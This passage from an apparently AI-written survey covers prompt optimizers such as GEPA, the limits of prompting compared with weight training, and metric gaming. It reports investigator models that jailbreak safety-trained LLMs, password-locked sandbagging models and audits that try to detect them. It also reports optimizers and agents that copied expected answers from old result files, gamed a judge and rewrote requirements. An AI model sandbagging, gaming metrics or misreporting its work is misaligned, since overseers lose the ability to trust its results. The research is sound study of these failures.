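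Promptbreeder changes how it writes prompts but not how it evaluates them. Fernando and colleagues point out that it uses only the fitness function supplied from outside. Any flaw in that function therefore affects every tournament, and later prompts can exploit it. The search also keeps the order of model calls fixed, so Promptbreeder optimizes only text.

### How GEPA learns from failures

Promptbreeder learns mostly from scores, and a run took 1,000 to 2,000 fitness evaluations of 100 questions each, or at least 100,000 answered questions. GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, needs far fewer evaluations because a model reads what went wrong. It has become the standard baseline for newer optimizers.

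GEPA keeps a pool of candidate systems, which differ only in their prompts. At first the pool contains only the original system. Each round has six steps:

1. Choose a parent from the pool.
2. Choose one of its modules, taking the modules in turn.
3. Run the parent on three training tasks (the minibatch) and record what the module read and wrote, the scores and any written feedback.
4. Give these records and the module's current prompt to a language model, which reflects on the failures and writes a new prompt.
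5. Run the changed system on the same three tasks, and discard it unless its average score is higher than the parent's.
6. Test a surviving system on the full validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

Steps 3 and 4 contain the main idea. The records, which Agrawal and colleagues call execution traces, show where a pipeline failed, not just that it failed. In the Madeira example, the query writer might repeat the question, so the second search returns the same article about the parish. The feedback for HotpotQA lists the relevant articles the system has not yet retrieved. A model that sees the question, the poor query and the missing article can easily propose targeting the wider region in the next query. GEPA also instructs the reflecting model to identify "all niche and domain specific factual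 information" and put it in the prompt, which probably explains why the optimized query-writer prompt mentions Madeira.

Three tasks are too few to compare two prompts reliably. If the old and new prompts each had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the new one would still beat the old one about 34% of the time. By the same simplified calculation, GEPA would reject a rewrite that raised accuracy from 50% to 60% about 56% of the time. However, the small test saves many rollouts. The validation set for HotpotQA has 300 questions, so a rejected prompt uses 6 rollouts and an accepted one uses 306. With a budget of 6,871 rollouts, at most about 21 new prompts can have reached full validation.

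The choice of parent in step 1 keeps the search from fixating on one approach. Always rewriting the prompt with the best average seems natural, but Agrawal and colleagues found that this often leads to a dead end, where the search spends its budget on small changes to a prompt that it can no longer improve. GEPA instead looks at the validation tasks one by one, as in this invented example:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
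|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

Candidate A has the best score on three tasks and B has the best score on one. C is worse than A on every task, so GEPA ignores it. A and B form the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on every task. GEPA picks its next parent from the front at random, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each candidate leads, so it would pick A with a probability of 75% and B with a probability of 25%. B may contain a useful lesson about task 4 that rewriting A would never reveal.

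Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways of choosing parent prompts on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B. Pareto selection raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the four best. The average is better evidence than any single score, which chance could move by several points because each benchmark had at most 300 test questions.

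GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score on six benchmarks by 12.2 points, compared with 5.6 for the optimizer MIPROv2 and 6.1 for TextGrad. Prompts that GEPA had evolved only with Qwen3 8B still raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, which suggests that they mostly contain advice about the task and rely less on quirks of one model. An optional step that combines modules from separately evolved candidates increased the gain for GPT-4.1 mini to 13.3 points but reduced it for Qwen3 8B from 9.6 to 7.2.

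### The same search with the score reversed

GEPA's loop doesn't require the score to measure something desirable, so the same loop could find the trivia-filled prompt that made GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems. The optimizer could add information, but the prompt had to keep everything needed to solve the task. The search used AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 and produced a single text to put in front of every problem. Agrawal and colleagues then tested this text on the 30 problems from 2025, with five runs each, and accuracy fell even though the search had never used those problems.

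The drop seems to reflect a misread formatting rule more than a loss of mathematical ability, because GPT-5 Mini mostly copied the placeholder for the answer. The original prompt contained the same rule and worked well, so Agrawal and colleagues attribute the failure to combining a strict format with irrelevant facts. They propose using such prompts as stress tests.

A search that used a language model to propose prompts found one that meets an artifact constraint and still does harm.

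### What a sensible proposer overlooks

Nearly all of the $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 tokens are gibberish. A language model almost always proposes prompts that a person might consider reasonable instructions for the task, so a few dozen proposals can be enough. But the search can find a repair only if the model proposes it. If the chance of proposing the right repair is $\alpha$ in each round, the search takes $1/\alpha$ rounds on average. With $\alpha$ at 1%, twenty rounds have about an 18% chance of success, and with $\alpha$ near zero, more rounds hardly help.

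Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, found a fault in what they describe as GEPA's official starting prompt. It asks for output with two fields, the final answer and then the working. A language model writes from left to right, so with this order it produces the answer before doing any reasoning. On GSM8K, the small open model Qwen3-4B scored 23.81% with this prompt and 85.59% after the researchers swapped the two fields.

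Starting from the faulty prompt, GEPA lowered accuracy to 13.50%. The reflecting model, Qwen3-8B, responded to wrong answers with general advice to work step by step, verify each calculation and explain the reasoning in detail. It did not identify the order of the fields as the cause in any round. GPT-4o-mini also missed the cause when used as the reflecting model, and accuracy ended at 23.43%. The problem is not limited to this fault, since GEPA only raised accuracy from 20.67% to 21.68% when it started from a one-sentence prompt without any fields.

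The result was worse than the starting point, which is odd because GEPA keeps the original prompt in its pool. The prompt it returned must have done at least as well as the original on the validation set and then much worse on the test questions, so the search failed at selecting a prompt as well as at diagnosis.

Liu and colleagues built an alternative, VISTA, that separates diagnosis from rewriting. It uses one model to list several possible causes of the failures and another to write a new prompt for each cause, then runs a small test to find which rewrite helps most. It also occasionally restarts from a blank prompt. Starting from the faulty prompt, VISTA reached 87.57% accuracy. But most of its guesses about causes come from a human-compiled list of common failure types, which covers structural faults like this one. Without the list, accuracy was 22.97%. The experiment therefore mainly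 shows that people can direct the search toward a type of fault they anticipate.

The result also depends on the model. With GPT-4.1 mini on AIME-2025, the faulty order lowered the score only slightly (38.67% against 40.00% for the corrected prompt), and GEPA raised the faulty prompt's score to 44.00%. If a model reasons well despite a bad format, people may not notice the fault until they move the prompt to a weaker model.

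Other bad starting prompts have given GEPA much less trouble. *ESPO* (2026) introduces another optimizer that learns from errors and compares it with GEPA on seven datasets, starting from deliberately weak prompts. One of these told the model to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets. The weak prompts averaged 31.12%. GEPA raised the average to 70.91%, and the new optimizer raised it to 74.67%. Methods that don't reflect on errors did worse, and one that only added worked examples ended slightly below the starting point. GEPA probably had less trouble here than in the GSM8K case because the fault is easier to see. Someone who reads "lean negative" next to a cheerful tweet marked negative will see the connection, whereas a wrong sum looks like bad arithmetic regardless of the order of the fields.

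Several other variants from 2026 change which evidence the reflecting model sees or how the search spends its budget:

- *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) pairs failures with similar tasks that the system got right, so that a repair is less likely to damage what already works. One repair step raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 51.4% to 60.4%.
- Chen, Wang and Chen (2026), in *AdaGEPA*, replace at most one of the three minibatch tasks with one that targets a known weakness. With equal budgets, this gave higher average validation scores on six benchmarks. Choosing all three tasks by difficulty and coverage had helped early in the search, but the advantage did not reliably last.
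- *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) tries more rewrites in parallel and runs 20 full validations where GEPA runs 30. Its variants together led in seven of ten combinations of dataset and model.
- *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) gives the whole search to an agent that keeps notes on its progress. One of its notes on AIME was that rules added to fix particular training problems tended to make the prompt worse on others. This agent can also revise programs, which takes it beyond text-only optimization.

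An optimizer will probably not find a prompt that its current proposer would never suggest. This may offer an owner some protection, but only until someone replaces the proposer or gives it hints. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, giving the proposer a list of failure types was enough to make a failing search succeed, with the same answering model and metric.

### Models trained to write prompts

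GEPA's reflecting model has general skills and no special training in steering other models. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models for exactly that purpose. Their "investigator" receives a target output $y$ and writes a prompt $x$ that should make another model produce it. The training aims to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y\mid x)\big] + \beta_1 H(p_\theta) - \beta_2 H(p_\theta, p_m),$$

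where $p_\theta$ is the investigator and $p_m$ the target model. The first term rewards prompts that make the target output probable. The second rewards variety among the prompts. The third penalizes text that the target model rates as improbable, which discourages the gibberish that token-level search produces. The numbers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much variety and fluency count.

Generating an output from a prompt is much easier than finding a prompt that produces a given output, so Li and colleagues built their training data by starting with the prompts. They took the first 64 tokens of each of a million web texts, had Llama-3.1 8B continue them, and trained an investigator model to reconstruct each opening from its continuation. They then had the investigator write several prompts for each new target output and trained it to prefer those that made the target more probable.

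After the initial training, the investigator tended to rely on a single trick, writing "repeat after me" followed by the target. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a penalty for prompts that resembled earlier ones. The investigator then used other strategies, such as opening with a heading or summary that leads naturally to the target. To elicit the phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic", one prompt introduced a famous quotation by J.K. Rowling and included its first words.

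A target can also describe a behavior in general terms. One test used 3,600 targets, each of them any response that endorsed a particular common misconception. With 25 prompts per target, the investigator succeeded for 85% of the targets. For the belief that red makes bulls angry, the investigator asked what visual and sound cues matadors use to provoke the bull. A reviewer would have no reason to object to that question, but the model's answer included the color of the cape.

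The 85% success rate may be too high. The judge was another copy of the small model under test, and the answer about matadors mentioned the cape's movement as well as its color, so it only partly endorsed the misconception. An investigator that had learned only to reconstruct openings already succeeded 82% of the time, so the later training added little in this test. Each prompt also had to produce only one response, while an optimized system prompt has to work across all the inputs users send.

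Li and colleagues found that investigators could also get past safety training. The investigators wrote natural-language prompts of at most 128 tokens. On the standard test set of requests that a model should refuse, these prompts succeeded every time against Llama-3.1 8B, the model the investigators had trained against. The same prompts succeeded on 98% of the requests with a larger Llama model, but on only 16% to 28% with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two commercial models from 2024. Melamed and colleagues had found that penalizing unnatural text made optimized strings less faithful to the prompt they imitated. A trained prompt writer seems to avoid much of that trade-off, at least against the model it trained against, so rejecting unreadable prompts still leaves many effective ones.

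## What weight training reaches that prompt search does not

A prompt changes the text a frozen model responds to, while weight training changes how the model responds to any text. Training can sometimes make an answer common when no known prompt does, even one so rare (one in a trillion) that a few thousand samples would almost certainly miss it. Such an answer was already possible in a strict sense because, as Wahi notes, training only redistributes probability among outputs that the model could already produce.

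### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain prompting with Bayes' rule. Suppose a model's training data come from many tasks, where a task is any process that generates sequences, such as writing French recipes or recording chess games. At the start of a new text, nothing indicates which task it belongs to. The predictor with the lowest average error gives each task a probability, updates these probabilities as tokens arrive, and averages the tasks' predictions accordingly:

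$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_{\tau} P(x \mid \tau, s)\,P(\tau \mid s), \qquad P(\tau \mid s) \propto P(s \mid \tau)\,P(\tau).$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $x$ is what comes next, and $P(\tau)$ is how common task $\tau$ was in training. Training a network to predict well across all the tasks pushes it towards this ideal predictor, but limited data and imperfect training keep real networks from reaching it. On this account, a prompt is evidence that shifts probability from some tasks to others. Wolf and colleagues used the same calculation with only two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved.

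For any single task that occurred in training, some sufficiently long hard prompt makes the ideal predictor perform almost as well as if it had known the task from the start. Prompting can fail on a new task, because no amount of evidence can raise a prior probability of zero. For it to fail, the new task must also require behavior unlike that of any training task, which Genewein and colleagues concede is hard to judge for large models because their training data are so varied.

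Prompting can also fail if the owner wants a mixture of tasks, even when each task was common in training. More evidence usually narrows the range of plausible tasks, but a mixture requires the predictor to keep treating several as plausible.

### One coin and two coins

Genewein and colleagues tested these predictions on networks small enough to compare with the exact Bayesian answer. They trained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step) on sequences of 100 coin flips. Each sequence came from a coin with its own random bias, and all biases were equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal predictor gives the next flip a probability of heads of

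$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

Suppose the target is a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and a hard prompt can only be a string of heads and tails. After three tails, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of exactly 1/5, but one more flip that lands heads raises it to 2/6, or 33%, because three flips are weak evidence. After a prompt of 200 heads and 800 tails, the prediction is 20.1%, and another head barely changes it. Only a long hard prompt therefore keeps the ideal predictor close to 20%. Genewein and colleagues tried every hard prompt of six flips, and none made the trained networks optimal, but a soft prompt of six vectors did.

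Now suppose each new sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance. The best predictor for this task starts at 50%. After one head, the 80% coin is four times as likely as the other, so the next prediction should be $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$. A prompt of fifty heads and fifty tails matches the average frequency of heads across the two coins, but the ideal predictor treats it as strong evidence of one fair coin, and after another head it predicts only 52/103, or 50.5%. With no prompt, it predicts 67% after one head, which is close, but it then has to learn from later flips that the bias is 80% and not 70% or 90%.

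No string of flips solves the two-coin task, because when all biases are equally likely beforehand, the probabilities after any evidence form a single peak, and the task needs two peaks. Soft prompts, which the theory doesn't cover because they aren't made of tokens, improved the predictions but didn't make them optimal, and lengthening them from 6 to 25 vectors didn't help. Training all the weights made the predictions optimal, and so did using LoRA on the transformer. LoRA trains a small addition to the existing weight matrices.

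The result may not carry over directly to chat models. A coin-flip network's vocabulary is only heads and tails, so a prompt can't tell it that there are two coins, whereas a chat model can be told in one sentence. Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor can be prompted into any mixture if its training includes tasks whose opening tokens work as a program that specifies the mixture. They consider this construction very artificial, but instructions such as "reply in the language the user writes in" resemble it, because they describe a mixture and the model has learned from many examples to follow descriptions. The limit seems more likely to matter for mixtures that are hard to put into words, such as exactly how often a good editor would let an awkward sentence stand.

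### Whether a prefix can redirect attention

In 2023 Petrov, Torr and Bibi gave a mechanical reason why prompts might be weaker than training, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, restate before disputing it. If $o_i$ is an attention layer's weighted average at position $i$ without a prefix, then adding a prefix of $p$ tokens gives

$$o_i' = (1-\alpha_i)\,o_i + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,$$

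where $v_j$ is the vector contributed by the $j$-th prefix token, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of attention it receives, and $\alpha_i$ is the sum of these shares. The prefix shrinks the original average and adds something to it. It does not change how the rest of the attention is divided. If the word "archipelago" in the Madeira question received twice as much attention as "parish" before, it still does. Training can reverse that ratio, because it changes the matrices that determine attention. Petrov and colleagues concluded that prompts and prefixes can bring out skills the model already has but may be unable to teach a task that needs new attention patterns.

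The algebra is correct for one layer. But in a model with many layers, the prefix changes the vectors that enter the second layer, and these determine how that layer divides its attention. Wang and colleagues found that prefixes change the attention patterns of large models considerably, and that longer prefixes change them more. Prefix-tuning still did worse than LoRA on three benchmarks with a similar number of trainable values, so they propose a different explanation, that a long prefix takes attention away from the input while a short one has little influence on a long input. This resembles the dilution that Yu and colleagues analyzed for hard prompts. When Wang and colleagues moved the learned prefix out of the weighted average and into a separate trainable matrix, average accuracy across six tests with little training data was 29.4 points higher than with prefix-tuning and 8.1 points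 higher than with LoRA.

This is good evidence that the one-layer argument does not explain why prefixes are weak in large models. But it shows only that attention patterns change, and showing that a prefix can produce any desired pattern would take much more evidence. The objection therefore does not refute the weaker claim that prompts mostly bring out existing skills.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

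*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves a stricter limit for a one-layer transformer. Its dataset has only two examples, each with two input vectors. The last vector, $x_0$, is the same in both examples, but the model must turn it into a different output in each.

Because $x_0$ is the same in both examples, the vector that the prompt adds points in the same direction each time and can differ only in length. The first example comes out right only if this direction lies within a certain cone, and the second only if it lies within another. Wang and colleagues choose inputs for which the two cones do not overlap, so no prompt of any length can satisfy both examples.

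Training the weights avoids this difficulty because the layer's attention output differs between the two examples, and the small network that processes it next can learn to map two different vectors to any two outputs. In experiments with vectors of ten numbers, the error under prompt tuning stopped falling once the prompt passed a certain length, while LoRA reduced it to less than $10^{-10}$.

The inputs are specially chosen vectors that need not correspond to words in any vocabulary. Wang and colleagues leave open whether this construction extends to several layers. For deeper models, they prove a limit only under restrictive conditions, including a cap on the size of the soft prompt's vectors. When they tuned a soft prompt for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prompt's vectors grew steadily larger, so soft prompts may exceed such a cap in practice.

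These studies mostly concern soft prompts, whereas a text-only optimizer writes hard ones. A hard prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors all come from the vocabulary, so if no soft prompt can solve a task, no hard prompt can either. The two-example proof and the algebra for one attention layer therefore apply to hard prompts too. But when a soft prompt succeeds, a hard prompt may not. No sequence of six flips was equivalent to the six-vector prompt that made the coin networks optimal, so results for soft prompts can make text look more powerful than it is.

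### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The theories suggest that training should win whenever a task requires something new. The best-known direct comparison went mostly the other way. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model answer the same problem $G$ times and compares each score $R_k$ with the group's average:

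$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j.$$

Most versions also divide by the spread of the scores. The training step then makes answers with a positive $A_k$ more probable and those with a negative $A_k$ less probable. If all the answers to a problem get the same score, every $A_k$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Both methods started from the same Qwen3 8B systems. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task. Besides HotpotQA and AIME, the tasks were following precise instructions (IFBench), checking claims against several documents (HoVer), using an outside model without revealing private information (PUPA), and solving more mathematics problems (LiveBench-Math).

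| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average was 6 points higher than GRPO's, and its largest lead was 19 points. The often-quoted figure of "up to 35 times fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Over its whole budget, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

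GRPO's one clear win was on AIME, where short advice is least likely to supply what the model lacks. On HotpotQA, the query writer mainly needed an instruction to look for the missing document, which a prompt can provide. GEPA also learned from written feedback, while GRPO received only a score.

The table is weak evidence about what training can reach in principle. If Qwen3 8B were trained to imitate its own answers under GEPA's HotpotQA prompt, it would probably score close to 62% without the prompt. If so, there are weights that score much higher than GRPO's 43.3%, and GRPO didn't find them. GRPO may also have needed more training, since Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They trained with LoRA for the main comparison, but training all the weights gave a similar result.

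### Why later comparisons disagree

Studies from 2026 found that whether weight training or prompt search works better depends on the task. Wahi, Chang and Chen's *Naive Prompt Optimization* (2026) reports that a simpler prompt search is competitive, but that GRPO, a weight-training method, does better on some tasks.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B write strategies for 72 simulated sets of rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions. Another model simulated the outcome of each strategy and scored it. Some sets were real rules with later amendments removed, others had a planted loophole, and the rest had the same planted loopholes but were set in invented worlds. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes each method found with the same number of rollouts.

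| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many samples from the frozen model | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting with a list of closed loopholes | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real rules, which have many interacting weaknesses. In the invented worlds, it did worse than sampling from the untrained model. Each column covers only 20 to 32 sets of rules, and a language model decided which strategies matched a known loophole, so gaps of a few points mean little.

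Liu and colleagues got a more telling result when they trained the model only on the real rules and then tested it on the other two groups. The best of several saved versions scored over 15 points higher at finding loopholes in each group than models trained directly on that group, and it also beat every frozen-model method in the table. Reporting the best version somewhat inflates the figure. Still, training seems to have taught a general skill of looking for loopholes, and none of the prompt searches matched it.

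Liu and colleagues also report a 25-fold gap between the best scores of reinforcement learning and repeated prompting. Wahi cautions that this figure comes from a single example about social media engagement and is not a general measure of how much more training can reach than prompting. He recommends asking separately what a method can express, how efficiently it searches and how much information its feedback contains, because any of these can decide a comparison.

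A prompt optimizer's failure is particularly hard to interpret, because the optimizer may have missed a prompt that works. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to make Qwen3-8B endorse a user's actions in the same cases in which a human respondent did. GEPA used about 8,000 scored runs without finding an instruction better than the original. Perhaps no prompt can do this, since the task does look like a mixture that is hard to describe. But GEPA has missed better prompts on another task. In *GFlowPO* (2026), it reached 77.0% on a task called Letters List, while another optimizer, which trains a model to write prompts, reached 95.3%.

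Successes need the same scrutiny, because a higher score may not reflect a new ability. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to give exact values instead of decimals, write multiple-choice answers in a particular way and output only the final answer. These instructions turned near misses into exact matches with the answer key. The gain is useful to anyone who needs answers in that format, but it is what we would expect if prompts mainly select among things the model can already do.

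Developers can combine prompt search and weight training. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates between them. GEPA supplies several prompts at a time, and GRPO updates the weights on answers the model produces under those prompts.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

In most comparisons, nobody knows whether a suitable prompt exists. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building models for which one does. They trained each model to answer well if the input contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The ability to answer well remains in the weights, and the password is a short prompt that brings it out. They then tried to recover the ability by training without the password.

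For tasks with long answers, such as writing code and solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. The multiple-choice prompts already included a correctly answered example, but the locked model had still learned to answer badly. Training on a few hundred correct answers therefore recovered performance that including one in the prompt did not.

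Training on demonstrations from only one area of mathematics also unlocked the others. In a small artificial task, training also unlocked models that had learned the locked behavior from the beginning, though they needed two to four times as much data as models locked by later fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning was less dependable when the researchers had no demonstrations and could only mark answers right or wrong. It recovered most of the locked model's coding ability. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem, which left few successes to reinforce. Training can therefore fail for the same reason a prompt search can, because no attempt gets a better score.

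Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models are poorly suited to judging prompting methods because they did not try to make the models resist clever prompts. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) provide a tougher test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation. At the UK AI Security Institute and partner organizations, one team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Some underperformed unless given a password, and the rest were harmless models with odd habits meant to mislead investigators. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

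The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activations, and they classified one of the five models correctly. They then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored every sandbagging model's full ability, whereas prompting was unreliable. The investigators still classified only two of the five correctly, because this training sometimes improved harmless models too. Training on other tests, or training the models not to refuse, did not work.

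People wrote the prompts in this game, and an automated optimizer might have done better. Taylor and colleagues also note that a password lock may be easier to undo by training than underperformance that arises in other ways. Even so, the experiment shows that an effective prompt can exist and still be unlikely to be found. A password of ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have $10^{50}$ possibilities, and a wrong guess would give no hint of the right one. Training does not need the password, because a demonstration provides the correct output and the gradient indicates how to change the weights to produce it.

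An owner who limits an optimizer to text therefore gets some protection against well-hidden abilities. That protection disappears if someone learns the password or if unrelated wording happens to work.

### Simulating a skill and having it

The two-coin task shows how these limits can be compatible with the proofs that a fixed model can run any program. The coin networks had to give each prediction immediately. A chat model can be prompted to write out the calculation, multiply the probabilities and, if its arithmetic is right, arrive at 68%. The prompt makes the model follow a procedure made up of steps it could already do, but doesn't change its immediate guesses.

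Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they exclude prompts that supply the ability itself. By this standard, a prompt may tell a model to imitate a professional translator but may not give it a French–English dictionary. In the universality proofs, the prompt may contain both the dictionary and an entire program for using it.

Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an idealized predictor that considers every computable process. A prompt can make it approximate any computable source of text. In their proof, however, the prompt is a sample from that source, and a closer approximation requires a longer sample. Whether a short prompt could do the same is an open problem.

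The extra time can be an even greater drawback than the extra length. In Schuurmans and colleagues' translation of Turing machines, a single move of the simulated head can take almost a billion model calls, or more than eleven days at a thousand calls per second. A model with the skill in its weights uses it at normal text-generation speed.

A prompt that gave a model a complicated skill its weights lacked would usually be very long or make the system very slow, and either would be easy to notice. Giving the model a tool that runs Python can avoid both problems.

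## Prompts that raise the score without doing the task

A model can usually game a metric with skills it already has. A frozen model can flatter a user, guess with confidence or repeat phrases that a judge scores highly, and a sentence or two in the system prompt can make it do so every time. The limits on what prompts can teach therefore do little to prevent gaming when the metric is flawed.

### How a search exploits a flawed metric

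Wahi distinguishes the reward $R$ that the owner intends from the reward $\hat R$ that the optimizer measures. For a system $\pi$ that responds to a task $x$ with an output $y$, the averages over all tasks are

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \qquad \hat J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\hat R(x,y)].$$

The optimizer maximizes only $\hat J$. Metric gaming means that $\hat J$ rises while $J$ does not. Nobody can measure $J$ exactly, so an owner has to approximate it with expert review or with tests withheld from the optimizer.

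Suppose the Madeira pipeline receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and says "I don't know" to the other 40. A metric that counts only correct answers gives it 60%. A new prompt then makes it guess, and 4 of the 40 guesses are right. The metric rises to 64%, but users now get 36 confident false answers. If the owner values a correct answer at 1, an "I don't know" at 0 and a false answer at −1, the intended reward falls from 0.60 to 0.28 per question.

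An optimizer can exploit a flaw in the metric without detecting it. It keeps the prompts that score higher, and some of them score higher because of the flaw. This only happens when the error favors some behaviors over others. If a metric's only error is to add five points to every score, it still ranks all prompts correctly, so a search can't gain anything from the error.

An exploit in a prompt also spreads further than one in a single conversation. Wahi points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, whereas a misleading explanation may affect only one.

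### Failures in a production system

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running prompt optimizers on contract analysis, compliance review and software quality ratings. Much of the scoring came from a judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

In the compliance tasks, the system had to decide whether a contract clause broke the rules, quote the offending text and explain the problem. The judge compared its explanation with one written by a human reviewer, and sometimes failed a correct explanation because a standard phrase was missing. Without any hint about this weakness, the optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in finding defects did not change. Some of the newly passing explanations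 may have deserved to pass before, since the judge had been too strict about wording, but the score no longer measured whether the system understood the contracts any better.

Another optimizer was supposed to improve the judge itself by rewriting its instructions for rating code from 1 to 5. Success was measured by the average distance between the judge's ratings and a set of reference ratings. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the evaluation software could not interpret, and the software silently entered a 3 for every rating. The original judge had given too many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software selected the prompt with the placeholder. Wahi's team discovered this only through a human audit.

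In a third case, the labels were wrong. A fault in the software that imported the reviewers' decisions had marked some bad contracts as compliant, including one that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The system correctly reported the missing clauses, but the metric counted this as a mistake. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score by fitting the wrong labels but made the system worse.

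The most blatant cheating came from reading old result files, not from a prompt edit. In some early runs, agents had tools for reading files and worked in folders that contained the results of previous evaluations. They opened those results and copied the expected answers. On 47 contract cases they scored 100%, compared with 68.1% after Wahi removed the tools and the old files. On six sets of tasks, the cheating runs all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

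A badly written test case exposed prompts that raised the score without doing the task. It required the agent to report the period in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would do that, so a perfect score meant the agent had seen the answers. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately.

This case was a failure of permissions, which a text-only optimizer cannot change. But it can write a prompt that tells an agent to use permissions the agent already has. Wahi's automatic checks blocked three proposed edits that told the system to read files or run commands.

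One remedy is to improve the judge, which Wahi tried on 54 codebases. Four rounds of refining the instructions lowered the number of ratings that exactly matched the reference from 25 (46.3%) to 23 (42.6%). Telling the judge to give its reasons before its rating then raised the number to 28 (51.9%). Liu, Xia and colleagues had found the same fault in a starting prompt for GEPA, which put the answer before the reasoning. These differences are small, and a model had produced 39 of the 54 reference ratings, so the result is only weak evidence that better instructions cannot fix a judge.

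These examples show that such failures happen in working systems, but not how common they are. Most of the task sets had fewer than 20 cases, every model came from one family, and Wahi measured each pass rate only once. Outsiders also can't repeat the work because the systems are internal.

### Requirements that change during optimization

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) tried to measure how often optimized prompts game their criteria. Their optimizer, also called PrefPO, has one model compare the outputs of two prompts and another rewrite the losing prompt. They compared it with TextGrad, which repeatedly revises a prompt using a model's criticism.

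The test used 148 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. Singhal and colleagues chose requests on which GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. The optimizers rewrote each request separately, and a rewritten request counted as successful only if GPT-4o met every original requirement in all 20 attempts.

Many of the rewritten requests changed the original requirements. "At least 50" sentences became "exactly 65", a 300-word limit became 200 words, and some prompts banned words that the original request had allowed. GPT-4.1 voted three times on whether each prompt gamed the criteria.

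| Prompts | Met all requirements in 20 of 20 attempts | Judged to be gaming |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 84.5% | 85.8% |
| PrefPO | 82.4% | 37.2% |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 75.7% | 31% |
| Original requests | Chosen for failing at least once | 12.8% |

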